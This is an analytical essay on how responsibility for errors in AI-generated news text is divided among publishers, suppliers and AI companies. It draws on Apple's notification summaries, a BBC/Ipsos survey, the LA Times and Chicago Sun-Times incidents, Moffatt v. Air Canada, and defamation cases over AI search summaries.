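Apple brought news summaries back in iOS 26, first in a test version in July 2025 and then for everyone that autumn. 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26* shows that news summaries are in italics and have an extra line, "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which other apps' summaries don't have. The first time a news summary appears, the phone shows an option to keep or turn off summaries for that app.

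A reader who chooses news apps in the settings also sees a warning in red, which AppleInsider quoted as "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." The warning is frank, but it appears during setup, not beside each alert. It also leaves readers to check the original, though summaries are meant to save them from opening it.

| Period | How Apple marked a news summary | What a reader could learn from it |
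|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | The news app's icon and a small symbol | Whose alerts they were, and Apple's role only if the reader knew the symbol |
| From late January 2025 | No news summaries, and italics for other apps | Nothing about news |
| From autumn 2025 | Italics and the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence" | That software had shortened the alerts, and whose software it was |

The new line gives the method and the maker in four words, which is more information than most of the labels on the swimming pool page would give. It doesn't identify who will correct a mistake.

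There is little evidence on whether the summaries are more accurate now. In 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here's what's new*, a writer who used to see about one wrong summary a week could not recall any since the feature's return, and found no reports of new controversies. This is one person's experience with all kinds of apps, not just news. heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*, written during the test period, was more doubtful. Apple's guide to version 27 of its Vision Pro headset software explains how to choose which apps get notification summaries, so Apple still offered them in 2026.

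Some distortions would not cause a scandal. In *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), the non-profit AI Forensics tested the model that Apple runs on its devices. In summaries of 200 generated news stories, the model mentioned the main person's ethnicity 53% of the time if the person was white, 64% if Black, and more than 80% if Hispanic or Asian. In 900 ambiguous social situations, it invented a connection 15% of the time, and 72% of those inventions followed a stereotype.

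The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* explains that the investigators reached the model through Apple's tools for outside programmers, so the figures may not hold for real notifications. But a summary that mentions a suspect's ethnicity when the headline did not can make the newspaper look prejudiced even if everything in it is true. Readers would have no error to report, and the newspaper would probably never hear of it.

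### Three ways of asking who is responsible

The BBC paid the polling company Ipsos to find out whom the public holds responsible for mistakes in AI news summaries. Their report, *Audience Use and Perceptions of AI Assistants for News* (2025), covers assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which write an answer from several outlets' reporting and usually name those outlets. It draws on an online survey of 2,000 UK adults aged 16 to 75 and six two-hour workshops involving 36 people.

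The survey produced three different figures for the news organisation's share of responsibility.

| Question | AI technology | AI providers | Government or regulators | News providers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should ensure that AI answers are accurate? | Not given | 36% | 31% | 23% |
| Who is to blame for an error? | 20% | 18% | Not given | 13% |
| Should the news source be held responsible? (timed) | Not asked | Not asked | Not asked | 35% agreed |

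With 2,000 people, each figure has a margin of error of only about two points, so the gap between 13% and 35% must come from the questions.

The first question is about a duty before anything has gone wrong. Someone can reasonably think that newspapers should monitor how AI companies use their stories, just as a manufacturer might check how shops describe its products. The second question is about fault after a mistake, and it lists the technology and the company that makes it as separate answers, which together received 38%. If each person could pick only one answer, people chose AI companies about 1.6 times as often as news providers on duty, and chose the two AI answers combined about three times as often as news providers on blame. People seem more willing to give publishers a duty than to say that they caused the mistake.

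The timed question worked differently. Ipsos showed people statements and recorded how quickly they agreed or disagreed, on the theory that a fast answer reveals an attitude people might soften if they thought about it. The BBC and Ipsos call such answers instinctive. People didn't have to choose between the news source and anyone else, so someone could agree that the source should be held responsible and then agree just as quickly that the AI company should be too. People also tend to agree with survey statements, which would push the figure up.

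The 35% figure is the share of people who, when asked about the news provider alone, quickly agreed that it bears some responsibility, not the provider's share of the blame. It may still be the more useful number for a newspaper worried about its reputation, because a reader who sees a false headline beside the newspaper's name is also thinking about one organisation, not choosing from a list.

Another Ipsos survey for the BBC from the same spring shows how much the wording of the question matters. In *Generative AI and Audiences*, 63% look to government and independent regulators to govern AI in the media, about twice the 31% who gave them the job of ensuring accuracy. Ipsos adds that people "still hold media brands directly responsible", but gives no figure.

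### Wrong dates and changed meanings

The workshops also explored how the kind of mistake affects who gets blamed. Participants saw real answers from AI assistants that each contained one of four errors: a wrong fact, an opinion stated as fact, a claim credited to the wrong outlet, or an opinion that the original articles did not contain. People mostly faulted the tool for slips such as a wrong date, and one woman asked how AI could get dates wrong when so many articles had them right. They became more suspicious of the named news source and the way it worked when the mistake changed the meaning of the story, for example by misreporting key figures or presenting an opinion as fact.

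BBC and Ipsos found that many people assume a machine is less prone to error or bias than a person, which may explain why a worse mistake moves the blame away from the party that made it. Someone who believes this can accept that software got a date wrong, but if the summary takes sides, they may blame the news outlet, the only other party on the screen. Readers may also associate slanted or misleading stories with newspapers from long experience.

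This is bad for the BBC, because reporting a suicide that never happened is much closer to changing a story's meaning than to getting a date wrong. So is the summary that turned the swimming pool's year-long closure into a permanent one. If that summary had only moved the council's vote from Tuesday to Monday, readers would probably have blamed the software.

Blaming the publisher is usually a mistake, although a summary can repeat a reporter's error. Ponsford (2025), in *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong*, reported on a test in which journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked 2,709 answers from four AI assistants. They found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the answers and significant sourcing problems in 31%. If 2% of the answers were wrong because the original article was wrong, the assistants would still have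 introduced the errors in nine in ten of the inaccurate answers. A reader with no other information should therefore suspect the summary first. The assistants date from spring 2025, and newer ones may add fewer errors, which would make it more reasonable to suspect the article.

Sourcing mistakes can lead readers to blame an outlet that had nothing to do with the story. When asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini cited a satirical item on Radio France as its source but linked to a YouTube video from The Telegraph. A reader who objected to the answer might have wrongly complained to either outlet.

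One workshop participant saw the BBC among an answer's sources and wondered "what's the BBC doing involved in this?" Another thought people might start to distrust the BBC and said "it's not really fair for them". Her remark shows that some readers can tell the AI is at fault rather than the BBC, but it is weaker evidence that other readers can't.

#### What the survey could have measured

In the experiment, half of the 2,000 people saw an AI summary with no comment. The other half saw one with a note saying that journalists had checked it and what type of errors they had found. The share of people who quickly rejected the statement "I trust Gen AI to summarise news for me" was 11 points higher in the group that saw the note.

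The same comparison could have shown how far trust in the named news outlet fell, but BBC and Ipsos give no such figure. They still conclude that the damage extends "most critically" to the original source. They base this on the questions about responsibility and on the workshops, whose 36 participants had just spent two hours discussing AI mistakes and so were not typical readers. The often-quoted 84% who thought a factual error would have a major impact on their trust were predicting their own reaction, and they were asked about trust in the AI summary rather than in the news outlet.

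The note may also have affected the answers about blame. It began with "Journalists have checked this response", which presents journalists as the people who catch mistakes. Participants who read it may have blamed news providers less than someone who finds a false headline on a phone would.

The BBC also has an interest in the result. It had complained to Apple five months before the survey, and it is in dispute with AI companies over how they use its journalism. Almost three times as many respondents blamed the AI side as blamed news providers, yet the report's summary gives more space to the blame on news providers. The BBC's interest may explain that emphasis, but it is no reason to doubt the figures.

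People who use ChatGPT have opened a separate product, and the outlet's name is a citation inside its answer, whereas the BBC's name was the heading of Apple's notification. The survey was openly about AI, so participants could hardly miss that a machine had written the text, but many people who saw the Mangione alert may not have known. They were therefore probably more likely to blame the BBC than survey participants were to blame news providers. The survey suggests that Apple's new line will not remove all of this blame, since 13% blamed news providers even when they knew that AI was involved.

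### Experiments on dividing the blame

No published experiment seems to have tested how naming a supplier affects blame for errors in news. Researchers would have to put an error in a news item, vary whose name appears beside it, and ask people how much they blame each party. The University of Kansas study varied the byline on one story, but it examined how readers thought the story had been made. The closest evidence on blame comes from studies of AI in other settings.

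In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), 50 people read about a user who asks an AI system to make some money, which it does by hacking into bank accounts. Participants rated the AI's blame at 78.4 on average and the user's at 45, although the ratings varied widely. A fifth mentioned the AI's autonomy when they explained their answers. A newspaper that asks a model for a harmless summary and gets a false one is in a similar position to the user, so readers who know about the model may blame it more than the newspaper. But a newspaper, unlike that user, has a professional duty to check what it publishes.

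In an older experiment, *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023), participants separately judged an AI system involved in hiring, its developer and its user. When the system explained a rejection in terms that discriminated by gender, people blamed the developer and the user more, but did not blame the system more. This fits the workshops quite well. People blame the machine for an error that looks like a technical fault, but look for the humans behind one that looks like prejudice. However, the hiring experiment named the developer, whereas most readers of the false headline about Mangione could find only the BBC to blame.

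Some people blame the machine itself, which can't apologise or print a correction. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026) asks mock jurors to divide the fault for an accident or other harm, and then to divide it again with the AI removed from the list. In the BBC survey, 20% blamed the technology. If those people had been told to choose somebody else, and had split between AI providers and news providers in the same proportion as everyone else, the news providers' share would have risen from 13% to about 21%. If they had all chosen the AI providers, it would have stayed at 13%. The survey results don't show which is closer to the truth. A label that reads "AI-generated", with no company's name, invites readers to blame the technology instead of a company that could correct the mistake.

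Psychologists disagree about whether people blame machines more than humans for the same act. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* cites one study in which people blamed an automated driver less than the human sharing the driving when both had made a mistake, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested. Studies of cars or bank accounts are therefore a poor guide to how readers will react to a news alert.

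Journalists' views are closer to the traditional answer. In the interviews for *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (2026), six participants assigned responsibility for AI errors to a human author or editor, mostly in response to hypothetical cases. One of them placed it with management unless the employee had been careless or had skipped the approval procedure, arguing that no organisation could employ 15,000 people to check everything its AI wrote. The paper compares the position of front-line staff to what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision, the person in an organisation who is nearest to an accident takes the blame for a system they don't fully control.

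The term fits the BBC's position with Apple even better. An editor who approves a model's draft has at least read it, and Bloomberg's journalists could take a bad summary down. The BBC had no chance to read Apple's summaries and no way to remove them itself.

The missing experiment could compare Apple's successive designs by showing people the same false headlines with the news app's icon and a small symbol, with the line "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", or with Apple's icon in place of the news app's. Half of the headlines would contain a wrong date and the other half a changed meaning. Each participant would separately rate how much they blame the news outlet, Apple and the software, and then choose one organisation to complain to. Detecting a fall from 13% to 8% in the share who chose the news outlet would take about 600 people for each design.

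## Two newspapers that ran AI text supplied by other companies

Unlike the BBC, which never agreed to publish Apple's summaries, two American newspapers chose to run AI text supplied by other companies in the spring of 2025. The Los Angeles Times added a labelled AI panel to its opinion columns, and one panel appeared to excuse the Ku Klux Klan. Two months later, the Chicago Sun-Times distributed a summer supplement that recommended books that did not exist, without making clear to readers that the supplement came from outside the paper.

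### The panel on the opinion pages

Patrick Soon-Shiong, who owns the Los Angeles Times, wanted its opinion pages to reflect a wider range of views. On 3 March 2025 the paper began labelling pieces written from a point of view as "Voices" and adding an AI feature called Insights to some of them, as Soon-Shiong explained in *A letter to readers* (2025). Readers who clicked the Insights button saw a rating of the column's politics, a summary of its argument and an opposing view, according to *Don't like a columnist's opinion?*, an Associated Press story in the Dayton Daily News.

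The letter gave readers more information than most AI labels do. Soon-Shiong wrote that AI generated the analysis, that the paper's editorial staff did not create it, that the technology was experimental, and that readers should report errors on the Insights page. But he did not say who had made the text. A July 2026 copy of the page, Los Angeles Times' *L.A. Times Insights*, keeps the disclaimer about the staff but has no warning that the technology is experimental, and it has a request for "feedback" instead of error reports.

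News outlets named different companies as the maker of the L.A. Times' AI tool. The A.V. Club's *It didn't take long for the L.A. Times' new AI to defend* and Vice named Particle, an AI company. The Daily Beast's *MAGA Newspaper Owner's AI Bot Defends KKK* and Futurism named Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. Reilly's *The LA Times' new AI tool sympathized with the KKK* reported that Soon-Shiong told CNN the paper's own publishing system, Graphene, assessed each column's bias with help from outside models.

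The accounts are consistent if Particle supplied the political rating, Perplexity wrote the opposing views, and Graphene put both on the page. The Decoder also links Particle to the rating scale. Neither the letter nor the Insights page names any of the three.

### What the panel added to a column about the Klan

On 25 February the columnist Gustavo Arellano wrote about Anaheim, a city near Los Angeles that removed four Klan members from its council a century ago. He called the Klan a stain on the city and urged people to remember it. Insights launched a week later and added its panel to the column.

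According to the panel's "Different views on the topic" section, local histories occasionally present the 1920s Klan as a product of "white Protestant culture" responding to social change "rather than an explicitly hate-driven movement, minimizing its ideological threat". Ryan Mac, a New York Times reporter, posted the passage on Bluesky on 4 March, and the Los Angeles Times removed the panel from the column within hours.

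Whether the passage defended the Klan is debatable. It describes local accounts that play down the Klan, then criticises those accounts in its last four words. Arellano thought the AI "actually got that right", because people in Orange County had long minimised the Klan. TheWrap's *The LA Times Has 'Moved On' From AI-Driven Bias Meter* reports that the managing editor, Hector Becerra, told staff in April that the text "did not defend the KKK" but was written "almost, like, backwards". He was angry at other media for getting it wrong.

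The Associated Press and CNN quoted the sentence unfairly, leaving out its last four words. But Vice printed the whole sentence and still read it as a defence of the Klan, so careless quotation can't be the only explanation. The heading probably contributed, because Arellano had condemned the Klan and readers would expect a "different view" to disagree with him. An accurate AI label could not prevent that misreading, because readers were confused about the sentence's purpose, not about who had written it.

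The panel also made claims about the human-written part of the page. It rated an article by Scott Jennings, a Republican consultant, as centrist, and its reply left out President Trump's threat to withhold federal aid after the Los Angeles wildfires. It rated Matt Lewis, a columnist who calls himself a Reagan Republican, as "center-left". Lewis was amused and thought the counterpoints were fair. Readers could easily have mistaken that rating for the newspaper's own opinion of its columnist unless they read the disclaimer.

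Soon-Shiong had seen neither the column nor the panel when CNN interviewed him hours after the removal. He argued that the removal showed the system had "checks and balances", but the check came from a reporter at a rival newspaper, after publication. He also said that people oversaw the tool but could hardly validate every response in real time at that scale. The paper had chosen that scale, including by adding panels to columns that were already online. It could have started with new columns and had an editor read each panel before it was published.

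Reilly also described a review by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry. It found that some of the panel's citations led to weak sources and others to sources that did not contain the point in question. These faults undermined the only safeguard for readers who doubted a panel, which was to check the text against its citations.

### Fifteen books, ten of them invented

The Chicago supplement, "Heat Index: Your Guide to the Best of Summer", appeared on Sunday 18 May 2025 in print and in the e-paper, a digital copy of the printed pages. It had 64 pages, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. It included recipes, smartphone advice, instructions about hammocks and a list of 15 books to read over the summer.

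The list credited well-known novelists with books they had not written, such as *Tidewater* by Isabel Allende. Only the last five titles were real, and CBS News noted that none of those was new. PEN America reported that Min Jin Lee told her followers she had not written *Nightshade Market* and was not going to.

Marco Buscaglia, a freelance writer, had compiled the list with AI. In 404 Media's *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List*, he admitted the mistake and described his deep embarrassment. He said he sometimes used AI for background and always checked the results, but had not checked them this time.

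Buscaglia worked for King Features, a syndicate (a company that sells ready-made material to many newspapers) owned by the publisher Hearst. The Sun-Times' circulation department, which sells and distributes the paper, had licensed the supplement. Nobody at Chicago Public Media, the paper's owner, had read it. Its spokesman Victor Lim told 404 Media that the company had historically not reviewed inserts it bought from King Features (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). In a longer quotation given by Willison (2025), he said this was mainly because the inserts came from a newspaper publisher.

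The Philadelphia Inquirer had run the same supplement on 15 May, according to Fortune (2025). The invented titles became national news five days later, on 20 May.

Melissa Bell, the chief executive of Chicago Public Media, called the errors unacceptable. She said it was "equally unacceptable" that the paper had not made clear to readers that the section came from outside the newsroom, Xataka On's *The Chicago Sun-Times Published a Summer Reading List* reported.

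### From the model to the reader

The two chains look alike from a distance, but people at each link knew different things.

| Link | Los Angeles Times panel | Chicago Sun-Times supplement |
|---|---|---|
| AI company | Perplexity for the opposing views, and apparently Particle for the rating | Bell's statement mentioned only "an AI agent" |
| Supplier | The AI companies sold to the paper, whose own system assembled the panel | King Features, whose role the paper had not made clear |
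| Writer | None, because a model wrote the text | Buscaglia, who knew he had used AI and had not checked the list |
| Check before publication | No journalist read it | Nobody at the Sun-Times read it, and it is unclear who edited it at King Features |
| Publisher | Knew that AI wrote the text and that its journalists had not read it | Knew that it had not read the text, but apparently not that AI was involved |

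The Los Angeles Times could label its panel because it knew it had bought an AI product. The Sun-Times had bought a magazine syndicated by King Features, which said that Buscaglia had not disclosed his use of AI, so neither company could have passed that information on. A supplier's declaration or a signed record would also have left out the AI use if Buscaglia had described the list as his own work.

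Before publication, the Sun-Times did know that the supplement came from King Features and that nobody in the newsroom had read it. It could have printed both facts on the cover without knowing whether AI had been used. Axios' *Sun-Times fallout* (2025) reports that in 2012 the Sun-Times and the Chicago Tribune stopped using articles from Journatic, a company accused of plagiarism and fake bylines. An AI label would have been irrelevant to Journatic's articles, but a notice that an outside company had supplied the text would have been useful in both cases.

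At both newspapers, people outside the newsroom decided to publish the text: the owner in Los Angeles and the circulation department in Chicago. Journalists who had neither written nor approved it then had to work under the same newspaper's name. Readers can't see which department published a page, and on the Chicago pages they had little reason to ask.

### Who took the blame

In Los Angeles most of the criticism fell on Soon-Shiong, and Perplexity and Particle got far less attention. The Daily Beast called the tool a newspaper owner's "AI bot", and Vice mocked Soon-Shiong for promising to end the "echo chamber" of the news. The newsroom's union doubted that analysis its members had not vetted would increase trust, and it thought the money should have gone to journalists. *Incident 964* in the AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists Perplexity as the developer,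 and the newspaper and its owner as the deployers. It also lists the newspaper and its readers among the victims.

The Australian university UTS (2025) reports that some readers cancelled their subscriptions. The panel's effect is hard to separate from that of older grievances, because the paper had already lost more than 7,000 subscribers in October 2024, the month Soon-Shiong blocked its endorsement of Kamala Harris.

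Nobody appears to have lost work over the panel, and Soon-Shiong did not apologize in his CNN interview. He called the incident "a good lesson" that AI was "not fully there yet". The paper removed the panel from Arellano's column but kept Insights on other opinion pieces. As before, it did not use Insights on news stories. Becerra said he was relieved that a separate "bias meter", which Soon-Shiong had also wanted, had never appeared.

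In the Chicago case, Buscaglia lost the most. King Features fired him after he had accepted the blame "100 percent". The Chicago columnist Telander wrote in *What the Sun-Times' AI blunder says about the future of journalism* that "everybody blamed everybody" down the food chain, and noted that Buscaglia had also mentioned a lack of oversight. The complaint about oversight is partly fair. Buscaglia made the mistake, but King Features sold the list, two large newspapers distributed it, and any of them could have caught the error.

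The Sun-Times first replied publicly that the supplement was "not editorial content" and that the newsroom had neither created nor approved it. This was true, but Mediaite's *Chicago Sun-Times Apologizes to Readers for AI-Created Summer Reading List* described the response as scepticism and mockery. After the paper issued a fuller statement, Popverse accused it of happily pushing the blame onto King Features. The paper's union used the phrase "slop syndication" and called on management to prevent a repeat.

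Bell apologised to readers, did not charge subscribers for the supplement, and promised to identify licensed material clearly in future. In a second apology on 29 May she wrote that the Sun-Times had become the "poster child" for what could go wrong with AI "even though it wasn't our actual work".

Bell had a point, because the Inquirer had published the same list first. Its publisher called the use of AI a breach of the paper's internal policies, but the coverage focused on the Sun-Times. Both newspapers had bought the list from the same company and published it under their own names. The pages that spread online came from the Sun-Times, and they were especially awkward because the list was printed opposite an advertisement asking readers to donate to the paper. Readers' anger depends on which page they happen to see as well as whose name is on it.

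### Would a better label have helped?

In Los Angeles, a clearer label would probably have changed little. The critics already knew that a machine had written the passage, and that was mainly what they were laughing at. Naming Perplexity might have led a few more people to complain to the company, but it would not have addressed the complaint against Soon-Shiong, who had decided to place text that nobody had read beside a columnist's work.

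The label may still have protected Arellano. Critics of the panel did not blame him for it, and Futurism praised his column. But the panel's text contradicted him, so nobody was likely to think he had written it. A prominent label would be much more useful on a panel that agreed with a columnist and contained a factual error, because readers could easily attribute the error to the columnist.

A label could have made more difference in the Chicago case. If the cover had said "Supplied by King Features. Our newsroom has not reviewed this section," readers who found the fake books would have known where to complain, and fewer would have thought that a Sun-Times critic had invented a novel. They would also have asked why the paper was selling them something it admitted it had not read. A circulation manager who had to approve that label might have asked the same question before the supplement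 was printed. If that had led someone to read the book list, it would have been the label's most useful effect.

These incidents give some support to the view that a publisher's name matters more than any label on part of the page, because the public held both newspapers to account although only one had labelled its AI text. But the papers also differed in many other ways. One had a famous owner who was already in a political fight with his readers, and the sentence that caused offence was arguably accurate. The other published a list of plain inventions that anyone could look up. We therefore can't tell how much labelling affected the reaction in either city.

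Both incidents are also known because they went badly. If a label on another newspaper's panel led readers to blame the supplier for a small mistake, the mistake probably never became national news. Judging labels only by scandals will therefore make them look less effective than they are.

A later case also counts against the strong version of the view. The investor Stanley Druckenmiller used AI to write an opinion piece criticising the US Treasury secretary, and Pangram scored it as 100% AI. *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* reports that the opinion editor, Paul Gigot, defended the piece and called AI "a fact of modern life". Like the Chicago supplement, the article ran under a publisher's name and contained AI text supplied by an outsider, but it had a named author who stood by every word, and the argument was his. The publisher's name seems to matter most when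 no one else named on the page takes responsibility for the text.

Separating blame for a mistake from blame for publishing it resolves much of the disagreement. Buscaglia and his AI tool made the mistake in the book list, and a good label can direct readers to them or to King Features. But the Sun-Times decided to sell the list to its readers, and no label can shift responsibility for that decision to someone else. The BBC made no such decision in the Apple case.

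If a disclaimer were enough to reduce a publisher's share of responsibility, newspapers would have an incentive to print one and stop reading the text they buy. The editorial exemption in EU law instead encourages checking, because it removes the need for a label only when somebody has reviewed the text. A supplement that nobody had reviewed could not have used the exemption, although the labelling rule might not apply to a list of beach reading at all, since such a list might not count as a matter of public interest.

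Newspapers can reply that they have always relied on outside work. A local paper doesn't phone the White House to confirm each Associated Press story, and readers don't expect it to. The paper trusts the agency because the agency has editors, a record of corrections and a reputation to lose. Lim's explanation about inserts from a newspaper publisher appealed to the same kind of trust. It was not absurd, but it was weak because the Sun-Times had apparently not confirmed the editing process it was relying on, and had not put the supplier's name where readers could see it and judge the supplier for themselves.

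Checking would also have been cheap. Ten of the 15 titles were invented, so an editor who looked up two of them at random would have missed the problem only if both were real:

chance of missing it = 5/15 × 4/14 ≈ 10%

Looking up a third title would have cut the chance of missing the fake books to about 2%. The same few minutes of checking in Philadelphia would probably have exposed them three days before the list reached Chicago.

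## Who answers in law for a chatbot on a company's page: Moffatt v. Air Canada

Readers can blame a newspaper for a supplier's text even if the newspaper owes no one compensation. The best-known ruling on whether a company must pay for its chatbot's mistakes is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over an air fare. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia, Canada, ordered the airline to compensate a passenger for a wrong answer from the chatbot on its website.

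### The chatbot's answer and the page behind the link

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, the reduced prices for people travelling because a close relative has died. According to the chatbot's reply, passengers who had already travelled could still apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued".

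The chatbot's reply was wrong. The words "bereavement fares" in it linked to another page on the airline's site, which explained that passengers couldn't claim the discount after their trip.

Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for CA$794.98 and, a few days later, a return ticket for CA$845.38. An Air Canada employee had said on the phone that the bereavement fare would be about CA$380 each way. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November and spent months emailing the airline. In February 2023 Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words", but pointed out that it linked to the correct page. The airline did not refund the difference.

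### Three defences that failed

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that it carelessly gave wrong or misleading information, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on that information and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", though the airline may never have put it that way, and called the argument remarkable. He replied that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. The defence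 would have been weak even if a person had given the answer, because companies are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers at work.

The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on the site. Rivers found that Air Canada had not explained why the bereavement page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate, so relying on the chatbot was reasonable.

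Finally, Air Canada relied on its tariff, the contract that governs its fares, but it did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant terms. Rivers found that it had not proved this defence.

He awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between what the flights had cost and what he calculated they would have cost at the bereavement fare, with taxes and fees. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. The award seems to be $20 too low, because the decision contains two mistakes in addition, both in the airline's favour. The two tickets cost $1,640.36 and not $1,630.36, and the discounted flight to Toronto would have cost $464.23 and not $474.23. The correct sum is:

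(794.98 + 845.38) − (464.23 + 505.25) = $670.88

### What a better label would have changed

Both sides accepted that Moffatt had not been chatting with an employee. Moffatt therefore already knew what a notice such as "You are interacting with an AI system" would have disclosed, and Air Canada was still liable. The decision doesn't mention who built the chatbot. A supplier's name on the chat window might have reminded the airline whom to ask for repayment under its contract, but by Rivers' reasoning it would not have affected Moffatt's claim.

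A different notice in the chat window could have helped Air Canada, such as "This answer may be wrong. Our official fare rules are on the Bereavement travel page." The airline could then have explained why customers should trust the page over the chatbot, and Moffatt's reliance on the chatbot might have looked less reasonable. The decision mentions no such notice, so it doesn't settle whether one would have worked.

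The case also depended on a screenshot. Archives keep copies of fixed web pages, but a chatbot's answer may exist only on one customer's screen. If the chatbot's supplier signed each answer with the time and the company's name, a customer who saved the answer could prove what the chatbot wrote, and the company could identify a forgery.

For the newspaper with the swimming pool story, the ruling fits some wrong chatbot answers better than others. If the chatbot wrongly told a subscriber that refunds were available for 90 days, the case would be almost the same as Moffatt's. If it wrongly said the pool was closing permanently and a reader bought an expensive gym membership as a result, the reader would have a harder time winning. Rivers based the airline's duty of care on its commercial relationship with a customer, but many readers pay a news site nothing, and the newspaper doesn't sell access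 to the pool.

### How far a small-claims ruling reaches

The Civil Resolution Tribunal is the equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, according to Law360 Canada's *Air Canada's Chatbot case*. Its decisions don't bind courts in British Columbia or anywhere else, though a judge in a chatbot case could find Rivers' reasoning persuasive. The province's Supreme Court can review the tribunal's decisions, as it did with another airline dispute in *Air Passenger Rights v. WestJet Airlines Ltd* (2025).

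The case was also thinly argued. Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented Air Canada, and Rivers decided the dispute on written evidence without a hearing. The airline did not explain its main argument or submit its contract. A company that prepared its case more carefully might do better, especially if its terms clearly made the written fare rules override anything on the website.

The case also does not show how courts will treat a modern AI model. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt used it before ChatGPT was released. In his commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the Canadian technology lawyer Barry Sookman calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. That seems right, because the principle that a company is responsible for its own website is older than chatbots. The ruling is influential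 mainly because it applied that principle in plain words to a situation many people could imagine being in.

### Summaries of other people's pages

Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a customer about the airline's own rules. A search engine that summarises other people's pages can harm someone who never used it, and that person would usually sue for defamation, meaning a false statement that damages a reputation. The search engine can also argue that the information belongs to somebody else, a defence Air Canada did not have.

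Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, noticed cancelled contracts late in 2024. Former customers told its sales staff they had read in Google search results that the company had settled a state lawsuit over deceptive sales, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI generated claims*. The state had never sued it. In March 2025 the company sued Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that Google's AI writes above search results. It claims that none of the numerous sources Google cited for the allegation contained it. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that the information was false.

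The company put its 2024 losses at $24.7 million and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. No court appears to have decided yet whether Google defamed it. Google tried to move the case to federal court, but a judge sent it back to Minnesota state court in January 2026 because Google had missed a 30-day deadline, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026). In the legal blog's view, the case is stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost business.

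A German court went further in LG München I (2026), holding that an AI Overview is Google's own content, so Google could not use the protections that EU law gives to companies that store or find other people's material. In January 2026, two related publishing companies had found AI Overviews that linked them to subscription traps and invoices for phone calls that never happened. They said Google's AI had mixed them up with other companies. In its judgment of 28 May, the Munich regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

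PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* summarises the court's reasons. The overviews use their own words, they contain claims that appear in no source, and treating them like ordinary search results would leave victims without a remedy. Google said it would appeal, so the ruling is not final.

Four days later another German court, in Berlin, took a different view in a case about trademarks and unfair competition. It reasoned that users understand such summaries as information from other websites and that the search engine only provides the technical means, according to *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) by the law firm Grünecker. The firm thinks this view is closer to how AI search works and to the traditional distinction between authors and intermediaries.

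The two rulings concern different areas of law, so both could stand. But they differ on whose statement readers take a summary to be, which researchers could test by asking readers. The Berlin view makes most sense when a summary accurately repeats a false claim from a website, because the victim can then pursue the website. In the Munich case, the court found that the summary contained claims no website had made, which leaves only the search engine to sue.

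US law draws a similar line. Section 230, a federal law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. In a discussion recorded by the Hoover Institution (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that it doesn't cover text that a company's own AI writes. If he is right, Section 230 would protect a newspaper's AI summary no more than it protects an article by its staff.

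### Notices that AI may make mistakes

Companies have argued that a warning about errors stops readers from taking AI text as fact. Mealey's reports in *Google* (2026) that Google made this argument about AI Overviews in January 2026, in a US case brought by James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative. Keene alleges that an overview falsely described him as serving a life sentence.

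The argument has succeeded most clearly in Georgia, where the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI. The court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, after both sides had gathered evidence. It asked whether a reasonable reader would have believed the false statement in the circumstances, and whether the person who received it actually did. The evidence showed that the recipient had seen OpenAI's warnings. But the warnings were only part of the reason Walters lost, because he also failed to show that anyone at OpenAI had reason to know this particular output would probably be false.

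Google relied on the Georgia ruling when Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, sued over 22 AI statements from 2025, including invented accusations of sexual assault. In July 2026, the Delaware Superior Court refused to dismiss the case (*Starbuck v. Google LLC*). The judge would not consider the warnings yet, because the court had no evidence of their wording or prominence, or of whether people who searched for Starbuck had seen them. Under Delaware law, Starbuck also doesn't have to prove that a reader believed the statements, only that a reader would understand them as defamatory.

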